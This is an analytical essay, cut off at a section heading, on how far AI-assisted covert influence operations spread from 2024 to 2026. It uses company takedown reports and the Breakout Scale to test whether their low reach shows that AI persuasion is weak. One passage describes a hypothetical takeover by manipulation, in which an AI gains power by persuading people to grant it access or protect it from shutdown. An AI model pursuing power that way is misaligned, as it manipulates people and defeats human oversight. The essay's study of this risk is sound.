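# What the low reach of AI-assisted influence operations shows about the risk from AI persuasion

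## Influence operations, how their spread is rated, and why AI risk enters the argument

An influence operation is an attempt to sway public opinion or political decisions while hiding who is behind it. Governments, political groups and firms for hire run these operations, often using fake social media accounts, websites that pose as local news outlets, and invented experts. By 2024 some operators were also using language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write and translate text. AI developers and social media platforms have since exposed a series of these campaigns, most of which reached few real people. Some people treat this record as evidence about a much larger danger, that an AI system might one day gain power by manipulating people. They reason that if propagandists with modern AI can hardly find an audience, AI may not be very persuasive.

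Definitions of an influence operation differ slightly. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, uses the term in *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) for deceptive attempts to manipulate public opinion or political outcomes by people who conceal their identity or intentions. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, uses a narrower category called coordinated inauthentic behavior, which its *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) applies to networks of accounts that work together and use false identities to mislead people. Meta removes such networks for the deception, whatever they post and whether they are foreign or domestic. The content therefore doesn't have to be false. One Russian network that Meta removed spent part of its effort promoting genuine Reuters and Politico articles about a Kremlin envoy. A politician who lies under their own name, however, is not running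 an influence operation.

### What a takedown report contains

A takedown report is a company's public account of accounts it banned for misuse, usually with an estimate of their impact. Meta has published these reports since 2017. OpenAI began in early 2024 and issued its first report on covert influence operations that May. In April 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described an influence-for-hire operation that used Claude. By Meta's running count, networks from 81 countries have targeted at least 135 countries. Russia was the source of 53 networks, Iran of 41 and China of 14. Every network that Meta described in August 2026 identifiably used generative AI, in ways ranging from a synthetic profile photo to automated production of text, images and video.

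Two companies' accounts of one campaign show what a typical entry looks like. In August 2026 OpenAI described a group of Russian users who promoted the "International Burke Institute", a supposed community of experts in Israel with its own index of national sovereignty. OpenAI's account has four parts. "Actor" gives OpenAI's reasons for placing the users in Russia. "AI activity" lists what they asked ChatGPT for, mostly social media posts that linked to the institute's website. "Non-AI activity" covers the website, where 34 of the 36 articles that OpenAI sampled were copies of other people's work. "Impact" gives view counts, subscriber numbers and a rating on a scale of one to six.

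Acting on information from OpenAI, Meta found the same institute on its own platforms. It removed 7 Facebook accounts, 9 Pages and 8 Instagram accounts. The operation had about 200 followers on each of the two services and had spent around $6,400 on advertisements. Meta's figures alone make the campaign look smaller than it was, because OpenAI found that the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

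The gap comes from what each company can observe. A platform can see the accounts, followers and payments on its own service. An AI developer can read an operator's requests but has to search the open internet for the results. OpenAI acknowledged in its May 2024 report, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, that it does not always know how people distribute what its products generate. Neither kind of company has a record of what readers came to believe.

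### From content to action

To change a political outcome, the operators of an influence operation must produce content, get it in front of people, hold their attention, win their trust, change their beliefs and then change what they do, such as how they vote or what they decide as officials. If any step fails, the later ones fail too.

A little arithmetic makes this plain. Let *R* be the number of people who have the content put before them, *a* the share of those who pay attention, *t* the share of the attentive who trust the source, *b* the share of the trusting who change a belief, and *c* the share of those who then act on it. The number of people who act is

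*R* × *a* × *t* × *b* × *c*.

In an invented example, 10% of viewers pay attention, 20% of those trust the source, 5% of those change their minds, and 10% of those act. With a million viewers, 100 people act. With 300 viewers, nobody does. Even if the message were perfect and changed the mind of everyone who paid attention and trusted the source, the expected number of people acting out of 300 viewers would still be less than one. When *R* is tiny, the final result therefore carries almost no information about *b*, the quantity that claims about AI persuasion concern.

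The formula doesn't account for people sharing messages that impress them. A persuasive message can reach a larger audience this way, so *R* depends partly on the later steps. How much this matters is one of the main disagreements about the record.

Language models help most obviously with producing content. The operators whom OpenAI banned in 2024 used its models to write more text, with fewer language errors, than they could have alone. Distribution is a separate task, which means getting content to an audience through accounts with followers, advertising, news outlets or a widely used app. Ben Nimmo, a principal investigator at OpenAI, said the same operators still faced "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it" (Michigan Public, 2024).

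Later evidence also points to distribution. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes posts that one operator generated in a single batch. Some got tens of thousands of views and others almost none, and OpenAI judged that the popularity of the posting accounts was the likely reason. The posts were not identical, so this was not a controlled experiment. But the same model wrote them all, so the quality of the AI can hardly explain such a large difference in views.

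### Reach, engagement, persuasive effect and political consequence

People who ask whether an operation "worked" may have any of several things in mind. EU DisinfoLab, a research group that compared methods for assessing disinformation, found that they treat impact under different names, among them "effect" and "effectiveness". Four measures need to be kept apart here:

- **Reach** is the number of real people who had the content put before them.
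- **Engagement** is visible reaction to it, such as likes, replies and shares.
- **Persuasive effect** is the change in belief or behaviour among people who took in a message, compared with similar people who did not.
- **Political consequence** is a change in what voters or institutions do, such as a different election result or a dropped law.

Reach, engagement and persuasive effect can differ widely from one another and from an operation's political consequences, as an invented case shows. A coastal region is about to hold a referendum on a wind farm, and an operator wants to stop the project. The operator pays for a video advertisement, which achieves a large reach of 300,000 residents. The video collects 40 approving comments, all from the operator's own fake accounts, so real engagement is zero. A pollster compares residents who watched it with similar residents who did not and finds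 54% support for the wind farm in both groups, so the persuasive effect is also zero. The operator then settles the matter with an email to one member of the regional council, who believes the forged engineering report it contains and talks the other members into cancelling the referendum.

Real takedown reports contain milder versions of the same mismatch. OpenAI counted about 255,000 views on a YouTube channel with an AI newsreader, part of an operation it had first described in 2024, but found no sign that anyone had re-shared the videos or cited them in the media. For another operation, OpenAI recorded 150 to 350 views on a typical tweet and no likes, shares or comments. Engagement figures also need care because operators manufacture them. One Israeli influence-for-hire network in Meta's report ran clusters of automated accounts whose AI-written comments made its main accounts look popular.

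Persuasive effect is the hardest of the four to observe because it requires a comparison group, and companies seldom claim to have measured it. When OpenAI exposed a Chinese-origin campaign against the building of US data centres, it said the case's importance did not lie in any apparent shift in public opinion. Its evidence about impact was that the campaign had not spread beyond its own activity. Fraud is easier to observe than a changed opinion about NATO, because a victim's payment leaves a trace. OpenAI estimated that one romance scam built on its models was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month, although it relied on the scammers' own messages and could not verify their claims.

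### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates its cases on a scale that Nimmo devised before joining the company and published in 2020 through Brookings, a US think tank, as *The Breakout Scale*. Nimmo later restated it, with examples, in an essay for a collection by Smith, Bateman and Jackson (2022), *Perspectives for Influence Operations Investigators*. The rating is based on how many communities have been shown the operation's content and how many platforms it appears on. A community is a group of like-minded people who share a news source, such as the members of a Facebook group or the readers of a local paper. "Platform" is used broadly and includes newspapers, broadcasters and the public statements of celebrities.

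| Category | How far the content has spread | One of Nimmo's examples |
|---|---|---|
| One | One community on one platform | Twitter bots that repost one another while no other user reposts them |
| Two | Several platforms without leaving the original community, or several communities on one platform | Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation that posted forgeries on more than 300 platforms and forums, usually to no response |
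| Three | Several platforms, and several communities on each | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese operation, when influencers in several countries began to share its posts in late 2020 |
| Four | Uncritical coverage in mainstream media | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets from Russian troll accounts |
| Five | Amplification by celebrities, politicians or other people with a large following | Jeremy Corbyn, then UK opposition leader, presenting trade documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online |
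| Six | A policy response or other concrete action, or a credible risk of one | Pakistan's government summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event that an operation called Indian Chronicles had run |

The categories do not measure audience size. A partisan Facebook page with thousands of followers stays in Category One if its posts reach only people who already agree with it. A newspaper can lift an operation to Category Four without endorsing its claim, because uncritical coverage is enough to bring the claim to new readers. Nimmo placed celebrities above newspapers because a candidate who repeats a false story is likely to set off coverage in many outlets at once, and a pop star who repeats it reaches people who may have no interest in news.

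In the 2020 version of Category Six, an operation also qualified if it included a call for violence. The 2022 essay is stricter and requires an operation either to cause a direct effect in the real world or to show both the intent and the apparent ability to cause one. Generic threats do not count.

Nimmo also recommended rating individual moments instead of whole campaigns. One Spamouflage video was posted by a Facebook page with no followers and a cluster of Twitter accounts with cartoon cats as profile pictures, which rates as Category Two. Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted another Spamouflage video to 1.7 million followers, which rates as Category Five. A single rating for a campaign that runs for years may therefore describe either its peak or its typical reach, so it helps to check which.

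Propagandists want to change beliefs, but Nimmo's scale rates spread because he wanted a tool that investigators could use while an operation was still running. Posts, articles and public statements are visible at once, and other researchers can check them. Measuring an operation's actual effect on a society would take much larger data sets and analysis after the fact. According to Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* (2020), the scale lets analysts rate an operation without measuring whether it changed the behaviour of the people it targeted. For this reason the essay in Smith and colleagues speaks of "potential impact". Nimmo's guiding principle there is that an operation fails if nobody sees it, but does not necessarily succeed just because people do. A low rating is therefore fairly good evidence that a campaign seeking a mass audience did not reach one.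 It is less informative about operations that never needed wide exposure, and *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* starts from this limitation.

### The disputed inference

Takeover by manipulation is a scenario in which an AI system gains decisive power mainly by influencing people instead of by force or hacking. The system would get people to do what it could not do itself, for example to grant it access, to obey its advice or to protect it from being shut down. Such a scenario depends on how well AI can change what people believe and do, and the takedown reports look like a large body of evidence on that point, gathered from real politics and not from a laboratory. Hence the following inference:

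1. State operators, among others, have had capable language models and have used them in influence operations.
2. Those operations gained little reach.
3. So AI persuasion is weak.
4. So takeover by manipulation is less likely.

The first two lines are claims about the record, and a good deal of evidence supports them. In May 2024 OpenAI reported on five operations and rated none of them above Category Two. It added that the campaigns did not appear to have gained meaningful audience as a result of its services. That last claim is about uplift, meaning what an operator achieves with AI beyond what it would have achieved without it. Uplift is different from reach, because a campaign could have a big audience even if AI did nothing to increase it.

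Most of the AI-assisted operations on record had little reach, but there are exceptions. In October 2026, OpenAI exposed an Iranian campaign whose social media comments drew little attention but which had placed articles by invented journalists in about a dozen outlets, one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Among the campaigns it examined that month, OpenAI found that those that placed stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts (NPR, 2026, *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*).

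The step to line 3 is much less secure, because reach belongs to the second link of the chain and persuasion to the fifth. The step needs the further premise that either enough people saw the content to give it a proper test, or strongly persuasive content would have found an audience as readers passed it on. Line 4 also needs the premise that an AI system seeking power would rely on the same sort of persuasion as these operators, with no great advantage in skill or in access to people.

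There are three competing interpretations of the low reach of AI-assisted influence operations. The first is that low reach is a sign that AI does not persuade people well enough to overcome their indifference, which would at least partly support the inference that the risk is low. The second is that the operators had weak methods and no audience, so their failure did not test the AI. The third is that the reports are a poor guide to the risk, because companies measure the public spread of the operations they catch, while the influence that matters may be private, slow or undetected.

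## What the takedown reports recorded from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI has rated influence operations on the Breakout Scale since May 2024, so its reports are the easiest part of the record to compare from year to year. By October 2026 the company had exposed 30 covert operations, according to *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), a summary of OpenAI's latest report by the news site Bot Mutiny. The table lists the main rated cases in date order. "Origin" is where OpenAI placed the users, along with any sign of who employed them. It does not mean that that country's government was responsible.

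| Report | Operation | Origin | Use of AI | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Bad Grammar | Russia | Code for a Telegram bot, short political comments | 2 at most |
| May 2024 | Doppelganger | Russia | Comments in five languages, translated articles, headlines | 2 at most |
| May 2024 | Spamouflage | China | Posts in several languages, research, code | 2 at most |
| May 2024 | International Union of Virtual Media | Iran | Long articles, headlines, website tags | 2 at most |
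| May 2024 | Zero Zeno | Israel, a company called STOIC | Articles and comments | 2 at most |
| October 2024 | Stop News | Russia, apparently a marketing company | Articles, comments, images | 3, lowered to 2 in 2025 |
| October 2024 | A2Z | United States, possibly commercial | Invented biographies, replies in many languages | Top of 2 |
| October 2024 | Storm-2035 | Iran | Articles for five websites, comments | Low 2 |
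| October 2024 | Bet Bot | Unknown, working through an Israeli start-up | Replies and private messages promoting gambling sites | 2 |
| October 2024 | Rwandan election network | Rwanda | Bulk tweets for the ruling party | Potentially 2 |
| October 2024 | Corrupt Comment | Unknown | Comments against Alexei Navalny's foundation | 1 |
| June 2025 | Sneer Review | Probably China | Comments, posts, staff reviews | Low 3, if the engagement was real |
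| June 2025 | High Five | Philippines, a marketing company | Very short comments | 2 |
| June 2025 | VAGue Focus | Probably China | Posts, translated messages to possible informants | Low 2 for its public part |
| October 2025 | Stop News (return) | Russia, apparently a marketing company | Video scripts, articles | 2 |
| October 2025 | Nine-emdash Line | China | Comments on several platforms | 2 |
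| February 2026 | Two operations | – | AI-generated content | Low 4 |
| June 2026 | Tech and Tariffs | Probably China | Comments and cartoons | 1 |
| August 2026 | International Burke Institute | Russia | Promotional posts | Low 3 |
| October 2026 | Dark Clark | Russia | Mostly internal reports | 5 |
| October 2026 | Bogus Bylines | Iran, apparently for hire | Polished articles, pitches to editors, comments | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |

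### 2024: more accounts, but not more readers

OpenAI found that all five operations in its May 2024 report mixed AI-generated material with older kinds, such as manually written texts and memes copied from the internet. Some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts to create the appearance of a conversation. Others published the model's refusal messages by mistake. Bad Grammar, a group that posted about the war in Ukraine on Telegram, was named for its sloppy writing, according to GZERO Media's *Generative influence*. The same article notes that Meta had announced the removal of six campaigns the day before OpenAI published its report. One was an anti-Sikh network based in China that used AI to make images of floods.

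Spamouflage was active for years before its operators had ChatGPT, so its reach before and after can be compared. In those years most of its posts reached nobody, with rare exceptions such as one that Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted. By May 2024, its use of language models had not raised it above Category Two. The comparison is loose because platforms were also removing its accounts, but it suggests that low reach was already normal for such campaigns before they used AI.

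More than two billion people were due to vote in 2024, and many observers expected AI propaganda to play a part. That October, OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (2024) listed four networks that had produced some material about elections in places including the United States, the European Union, India and Rwanda. Only the Rwandan network focused solely on elections. OpenAI put all four in Category Two and saw no viral engagement or lasting audience for any of them. It had stopped the Zero Zeno network's comments on the Indian election less than 24 hours after they began.

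The most instructive of the four networks praised Azerbaijan so often that OpenAI named it A2Z. Its operators used OpenAI's models at nearly every stage. The models wrote biographies for invented people, analysed other users' posts, drafted replies in languages from Armenian to Polish, and proofread them. OpenAI sampled about 150 of the network's accounts on X and Facebook and judged that an operation of this size would once have needed a large team of paid trolls. But the most-followed account it found on X had 222 followers, and most had around 20. It was rated at the top of Category Two because real people did sometimes reply, often to disagree.

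AI let the few people behind A2Z run many more accounts, but with no visible increase in readers. It also left them dependent on OpenAI. When OpenAI banned them in early June, the accounts it had identified stopped posting and stayed inactive through the European, British and French elections. Some started posting again in late August, and a few of the new posts looked AI-generated, though not by OpenAI's models.

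A network in Rwanda that used AI posted thousands of tweets supporting the Rwandan Patriotic Front. No post that OpenAI found got more than single-digit likes, replies or shares. Some of the network's hashtags reached the country's top ten trends, but the party's official account, which had over 300,000 followers, was promoting one of the same hashtags. OpenAI therefore could not tell whether the network had made any difference, and rated it "potentially" Category Two.

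Storm-2035, the Iranian case, ran some websites that posed as American progressives and others that posed as conservatives. Microsoft exposed several of these sites in August 2024, and OpenAI then traced the same users to more than a dozen fake personas on X and one on Instagram. One operator asked ChatGPT for an article arguing that Microsoft's exposure of the sites proved Iran's cyber operations had more impact than Russia's or China's. Most of the operation's posts received few or no reactions, and OpenAI found no sign that people were sharing its articles on social media.

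### A hoax about AI that outdid the AI

The deceptive activity that spread furthest in the October 2024 report was a hoax about the use of AI. On 18 June, an account on X posted what looked like a ChatGPT error message. The message included an instruction in Russian to argue for the Trump administration on Twitter, and appeared to show that the user had run out of credits for OpenAI's GPT-4o model. Many people concluded that the account belonged to a Russian troll who had forgotten to pay for the service.

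OpenAI found that its models could not have produced the message. Its code was invalid, the model's name was wrong, and someone had apparently typed it by hand. The person behind the account was probably in the United States. They had used OpenAI's models earlier that month, but to start arguments with strangers about subjects such as motorcycles, fantasy gaming and whether the earth is flat.

A screenshot of the original hoax post showed five reposts, 14 quotes and three likes. Posts about the hoax spread at least a thousand times further, people shared it on LinkedIn and Reddit, and journalists began asking about it. OpenAI placed it at the upper end of Category Three and thought it would have reached Category Four if mainstream media had amplified it.

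This case complicates the idea that content needs a ready-made audience. The post itself drew hardly any reaction, but strangers still shared it in large numbers. OpenAI attributes this to the post's appeal to a belief many people already held, that Russian trolls are human and sometimes laughably inept. So a striking message can sometimes spread without an existing audience, as the disputed inference assumes. Still, this is one success selected afterwards from an enormous number of posts that didn't spread, and a person wrote it. It also confirmed its readers' opinions, which is easier than persuading Europeans to stop supporting Ukraine.

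### Stop News and the partners that never were

Stop News was the highest-rated real influence operation in the same report, but its rating turned out to be wrong. OpenAI began investigating after Meta described the network in the summer of 2024. The operators were in Russia and seemed to work for a marketing company. Besides their political work, they generated sales copy for businesses in the St Petersburg area, including a renovation firm.

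OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2024) describes the political side of the operation as websites that posed as news outlets in Britain and Africa, and X accounts that promoted them. The English content mixed British sport and culture with criticism of Ukraine, while the French content covered West African music and France's supposed failure to organise the Paris Olympics. The operators used many more AI images than other operations did, often brightly coloured cartoons, presumably to catch the eye. The operation drew little attention. Most of the X accounts had double-digit follower counts, and Meta counted 2,100 followers across everything the network ran on Facebook and Instagram.

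By those numbers Stop News belonged in Category Two, but OpenAI rated it Category Three, mainly because a Welsh school, a Yorkshire church and a Californian federation of business chambers appeared to have announced "information partnerships" with the operation's news brands on their websites. The brands would publicise the organisations and could in turn approach their members. The Russian marketing firm behind the operation seemed to have persuaded real community organisations to work with it.

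VIGINUM, the French government agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and independent researchers later showed that the partnerships were probably fictitious. The operators had exploited technical flaws in the external sites to add the text without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI lowered its rating of the operation to Category Two in *Operation "Stop News"* (2025).

By then the operators had returned. They had largely given up AI images and were using ChatGPT to write scripts for short news videos on YouTube and TikTok. They used other companies' tools to make the videos, in which an AI-generated newsreader read the scripts in French. The two channels had about 1,900 followers each. The 56 videos on TikTok received 5,855 likes, or about 105 each. Views ranged from 87 to 63,300 per video. The main X account for the African brand had 172 followers, and none of its posts had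 received more than four retweets.

Stop News's rating shows how much an operation's category can depend on one piece of evidence. Its follower counts were always low, but its apparent partnerships outweighed them because the scale rates operations higher when they spread into new communities. When the evidence for those partnerships was discredited, the rating fell, even though the operation's newer videos had by then drawn more than 250,000 views on YouTube. A one-step difference between two operations should therefore be given little weight unless the evidence behind both ratings is solid.

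### 2025: inflated numbers and unfamiliar clients

OpenAI's February 2025 report described an exception to the pattern of low reach. A Chinese operation that OpenAI called "Sponsored Discontent" used ChatGPT to write Spanish-language articles critical of the United States, and mainstream news sites in Peru, Mexico and Ecuador published them. Some were labeled as sponsored content, so the operation may have gained this reach by paying for the space. Even so, it put AI-written propaganda in established media more than a year before the better-known cases of 2026.

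The ten cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) include hacking and employment fraud as well as influence operations, and four of the ten probably came from China. One of the four, Sneer Review, is named after a campaign against a Taiwanese game in which players resist the Chinese Communist Party. The operators generated dozens of hostile comments about the game and then an article claiming that it faced a widespread backlash. They also targeted Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who has criticised Chinese investment in Balochistan, with a video that made a false sexual accusation.

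Some of Sneer Review's engagement may have been fake. Its two TikTok videos had 25,000 likes between them, and a typical tweet from its main account got about 10,000 views. But OpenAI saw the operators generate 220 comments about the Baloch video, which displayed 199 comments in all. If the operators wrote most of those comments, they might also have bought or automated the likes and views. OpenAI therefore rated the operation at the low end of Category Three only on the condition that the engagement was authentic, and said it would lower the rating if more signs of fakery emerged.

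High Five raised the same doubt on a larger scale. Comm&Sense Inc, a marketing company in the Philippines, generated thousands of comments of about ten words each, most of them praising President Ferdinand Marcos Jr or criticising his vice-president, Sara Duterte. It posted them under videos on five TikTok channels that it ran, each with between 6,000 and 12,000 followers. Some videos showed more than a million views and some fewer than a hundred. On Facebook, the company apparently aimed to flood the comment sections of news outlets, but its several hundred comments on one post by the broadcaster ABS-CBN were a small share of some 23,000. OpenAI rated High Five Category Two.

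The operation was rated Category Two despite a million views because the scale measures whether real people in new communities pick the content up, and OpenAI had little evidence that they did. The ratings are conservative in that they don't count an audience that might be fake, even though some of it could be real.

OpenAI's *Operation "VAGue Focus"* (2025) puts the public-facing part of a probably Chinese operation at the low end of Category Two. OpenAI did not have enough evidence to rate the covert part, which included messages that seemed designed to draw information out of individuals. One of the operation's X accounts had 17,000 followers, but it was created in 2014, abandoned after three days and revived under another name in 2024, so the followers may have come with a hijacked account.

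The last 2025 report covered Stop News again and added one new influence operation, Nine-emdash Line, which came from China and posted many comments on several platforms. OpenAI found that often only the operators' own accounts replied to or reposted its content. In the same month, OpenAI reviewed the more than 40 networks it had disrupted since February 2024, including scammers and hackers. It observed that they were adding AI to their existing ways of working instead of building new ones around it. It also linked the people behind A2Z to an operation Anthropic had exposed earlier in the year, which means at least one group had moved on to a competitor's model.

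### What Meta, Google and Microsoft found

Meta, which sees influence operations' posts on its own platforms, concluded in its threat report for the second quarter of 2024 that generative AI had given operators only "incremental" gains in productivity and content production, and had not stopped Meta from disrupting their networks. That December, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, reported that AI content about elections, politics and social topics had made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on Meta's services during the year's major elections. Meta also removed around 20 new covert influence operations that year.

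The 1% figure is reassuring about the fear of a flood of deepfakes just before polling day, but it does not cover all AI content. Fact-checkers rate only the claims they choose to examine, so the count would leave out a machine-written comment that merely praises a candidate, as well as AI text that nobody recognised as such. The figure also does not measure how many people saw the content or believed it.

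Generative AI had become a standard tool for influence operations by August 2026, when Meta found it in every network it described. Its widespread use is weak evidence that it attracts readers, because operators will adopt a free or cheap tool that saves an hour of translation even if it gains them no readers.

Google runs the Gemini models, so it can see operators' requests much as OpenAI can. In *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), its threat intelligence team described influence operators who used Gemini to research topics, translate and adapt text, invent personas and look for ways to extend their reach. Iranian operators accounted for three quarters of this use. The team saw gains in productivity but no new capabilities, and in a February 2026 update it again reported no breakthrough for influence campaigns.

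Microsoft's annual *Digital Defense Report* of October 2025 said the company had identified more than 200 instances that July of foreign adversaries using AI to create fake content online. This was more than double the number for July 2024 and over ten times the number for 2023. Part of the rise may reflect better detection. Despite the rise, OpenAI still placed most of the new operations it rated in June and October 2025 in Category Two.

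The four companies' findings agree on the main point, but they are not independent. The companies share tips, pursue many of the same operators and have a commercial interest in how dangerous their products seem. An AI developer would prefer the public to believe that criminals gain little from its models. But OpenAI has published ratings of Four and Five for operations that used its own product, which is hard to explain if it was only trying to play down the danger.

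### 2026: higher ratings

In a February 2026 report, OpenAI put two operations at the low end of Category Four, the level for uncritical coverage in mainstream media. The report included Fish Food, a content farm linked to the Russian Rybar network, and the operations Trolling Stone and No Bell.

The next report, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), described two more failed campaigns, both by groups of users who probably worked from China. One group posed as ordinary Americans and blamed data centres for high electricity bills. It posted links to genuine news stories, along with comic strips about the prices a power grid operator pays for capacity. OpenAI did not give this campaign a category. The other campaign, Tech and Tariffs, criticised American trade policy and had ties to accounts on X that falsely claimed ChatGPT had leaked their data.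 Most of its posts drew little or no reaction, and OpenAI rated it Category One, the lowest rating in the series since Corrupt Comment in 2024.

The people behind the data-centre campaign knew they had a distribution problem. In a work report they asked ChatGPT to polish, they discussed Facebook's groups, advertising tools and recommendation system, and proposed testing topics and formats on real audiences while keeping spare accounts. Better planning of this kind could increase an operation's reach even if its text were no better.

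The International Burke Institute case followed in August, at the lower end of Category Three. The two cases with the highest ratings so far came in October, in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*. Dark Clark ran a sham research centre in Latin America, and Bogus Bylines placed articles by invented journalists. Bot Mutiny gives Dark Clark's rating as Category Five, and Bogus Bylines' ratings as Four for its articles and Two for its social media comments.

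OpenAI had not used Category Five for any case before the October pair. NPR likewise reported that one Dark Clark campaign appeared to be the widest-reaching that OpenAI had come across, because it had drawn a public response from a politician. But the two February operations had already reached Category Four, so AI-assisted operations began to have a serious impact at least eight months before October. The articles that Sponsored Discontent placed in Latin American media suggest an even earlier start.

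Of the 15 operations in the table from 2024 and 2025, only Sneer Review remains above Category Two after the correction to Stop News, and its rating is conditional. Of the six from 2026, five are in Category Three or higher. The difference is too large to come from one or two doubtful ratings. But the comparison covers only published cases, and OpenAI chooses what to publish. It called the cases in its October 2024 report a sample. The table also omits some of the 30 operations. As investigators grow used to small comment networks, they may stop writing them up, and the average rating would then rise even if operators had not improved.

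OpenAI rates each operation as a whole, including everything its operators did without AI. The users behind Dark Clark mostly had ChatGPT write reports to their superiors, and unwitting local staff produced most of the centre's research. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) quotes OpenAI as calling this the most complex attempt at a front identity it had disrupted. Dark Clark's rise to Category Five is therefore evidence that a well-organised operation can break out while using AI, but very weak evidence that AI caused the breakout. Bogus Bylines is a better candidate for uplift from AI, because its operators used ChatGPT on the articles that editors accepted.

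An operation's low rating of One or Two can't simply be attributed to its use of AI, any more than a Five can.

### State operations, commercial ones and those nobody has identified

The inference from low reach to weak persuasion began with the claim that state operators have had capable models and used them. Most rows of the "Origin" column list Russia, China or Iran, but OpenAI has less evidence about who employed the users than those entries seem to suggest.

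Commercial operators account for a large part of the record. They include two named companies, STOIC in Israel and Comm&Sense in the Philippines. Stop News looked like the work of a marketing firm. A2Z covered such an odd range of subjects that OpenAI suspected a business with several clients. Bogus Bylines was consistent with a campaign for hire, although OpenAI could not identify the firm. The operators of Bet Bot, which was not political, used chatter about football to make fake accounts look normal and then sent gambling links in private messages.

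Commercial work can still serve a state. OpenAI judged that the users behind the data-centre campaign probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. Such a contractor may be paid for the number of posts or for an impressive report, in which case it can satisfy the client without persuading anyone. High Five's operators used ChatGPT to produce sales pitches and statistics about their own campaign, apparently for the current client and for future ones.

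Direct evidence that state employees were involved is harder to find. One user behind Sneer Review told ChatGPT that they worked for China's propaganda department, but OpenAI could not verify it. The Tech and Tariffs users used Chinese public security vocabulary but did not reveal which body they belonged to. The strongest case is an account that OpenAI linked in February 2026 to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement, who described large-scale "cyber special operations". Antoniuk reports that OpenAI did not attribute Dark Clark to a specific actor but saw signs of a connection to a Russian organisation known as Politology or La Compania, reportedly a successor to the late Yevgeny Prigozhin's influence operations.

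It is still unclear who was behind some other operations. OpenAI traced the Rwandan network to people in Rwanda but did not say who, if anyone, had directed them. It gave no origin for Corrupt Comment, which attacked the foundation that Navalny had set up in Russia and used accounts that mostly had no followers. The target suggests that the Russian state had a motive, but that isn't enough to attribute the operation to it.

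The failures on record therefore come from a mix of states, contractors and small projects of unknown ownership. They are good evidence of what a typical operator achieved with a language model between 2024 and 2026, but much weaker evidence of what a determined state could achieve with its best people. The one operation in Category Five may well have had such people behind it.

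## The case that low reach shows a limit on AI persuasion

The simplest explanation of this record is that few people wanted what the operators offered, and a language model could not change that. Two groups of researchers have developed this view most fully. Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier, who study media and cognition, published their version in 2023, before OpenAI had issued its first report on influence operations. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan were making similar arguments by then. Both groups expected generative AI to have little effect on elections, and neither drew that view from takedown reports. The low ratings of 2024 and 2025 fit their forecast, which makes it more credible than an explanation devised afterwards.

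### Demand, not supply

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, treat misinformation as a matter of supply and demand. Misinformation is false or misleading content from any source, so influence operations account for only part of it. Extra supply raises consumption only if people want more than they can already find, and the researchers see no sign of such a shortage. False stories are cheap to make and free to read, and many already online go unnoticed. The average internet user consumes very little misinformation, while a small group of very active users consumes most of it. These users seek it out, often because they are strong partisans or distrust institutions, and have no special access to it. Conspiracy theories are also available everywhere, but they are more popular in more corrupt countries.

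Suppose 500 people in a town enjoy false stories about the mayor, and each has time for two a week, so together they read 1,000 a week, counting repeats. If a language model multiplies the number of available stories by a hundred, they still read 1,000. The new stories take readers from the old ones, and residents who had no interest in such stories still don't read them. This limit on demand would explain why A2Z had no visible gain in readers despite having many more accounts.

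Simon and colleagues doubt that better writing would make false stories attractive to people who now ignore them. Forgers have had Photoshop for decades and often don't use it, perhaps because a polished image can look less authentic. Most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets and would never see the improved stories. Journalists can also use AI to improve their work. Because people see so much more reliable content than misleading content, AI would have to raise the appeal of misleading content 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to tip the balance toward misleading content.

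*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), written after the 2024 elections, extended the argument and gave more weight to trust in sources. A shaky smartphone video shared by the BBC will have far more impact than a flawless one from an ordinary social media user, because viewers rely on the BBC to check it. A model can improve the video, but it can hardly give an unknown account the BBC's reputation. Bogus Bylines got around part of this problem by getting editors to accept its ChatGPT-assisted articles, which then benefited from their outlets' credibility. AI can therefore help with trust indirectly, at least where editors are careless.

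Even trusted messages tend to have only a small effect on people. According to Simon and Altay, people usually adjust their beliefs slightly towards new information, but their attitudes and behaviour rarely change for long. Fact-checking, for example, reliably corrects false beliefs but has a negligible effect on how people feel about a candidate or intend to vote. A meta-analysis that Simon and Altay cite, with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, also found that people are good at spotting false news and are more likely to doubt true stories than to believe false ones.

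In the chain from content to action, weak demand and scarce attention keep *R* and *a* low, wariness of strangers keeps *t* low, and prior commitments keep *b* and *c* low. A language model mainly improves the wording and lowers the cost of producing it, but poor wording and high cost aren't what keep these numbers low. This is the best case for the disputed inference from low reach to weak persuasion, since readers who found the AI-written posts compelling could have shared them.

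However, the limit in this account applies to anyone who addresses strangers about politics. Human propagandists faced it before the operators used AI, so the operators' low reach does not show that AI persuades poorly when people choose to listen.

### The election deepfakes of 2024

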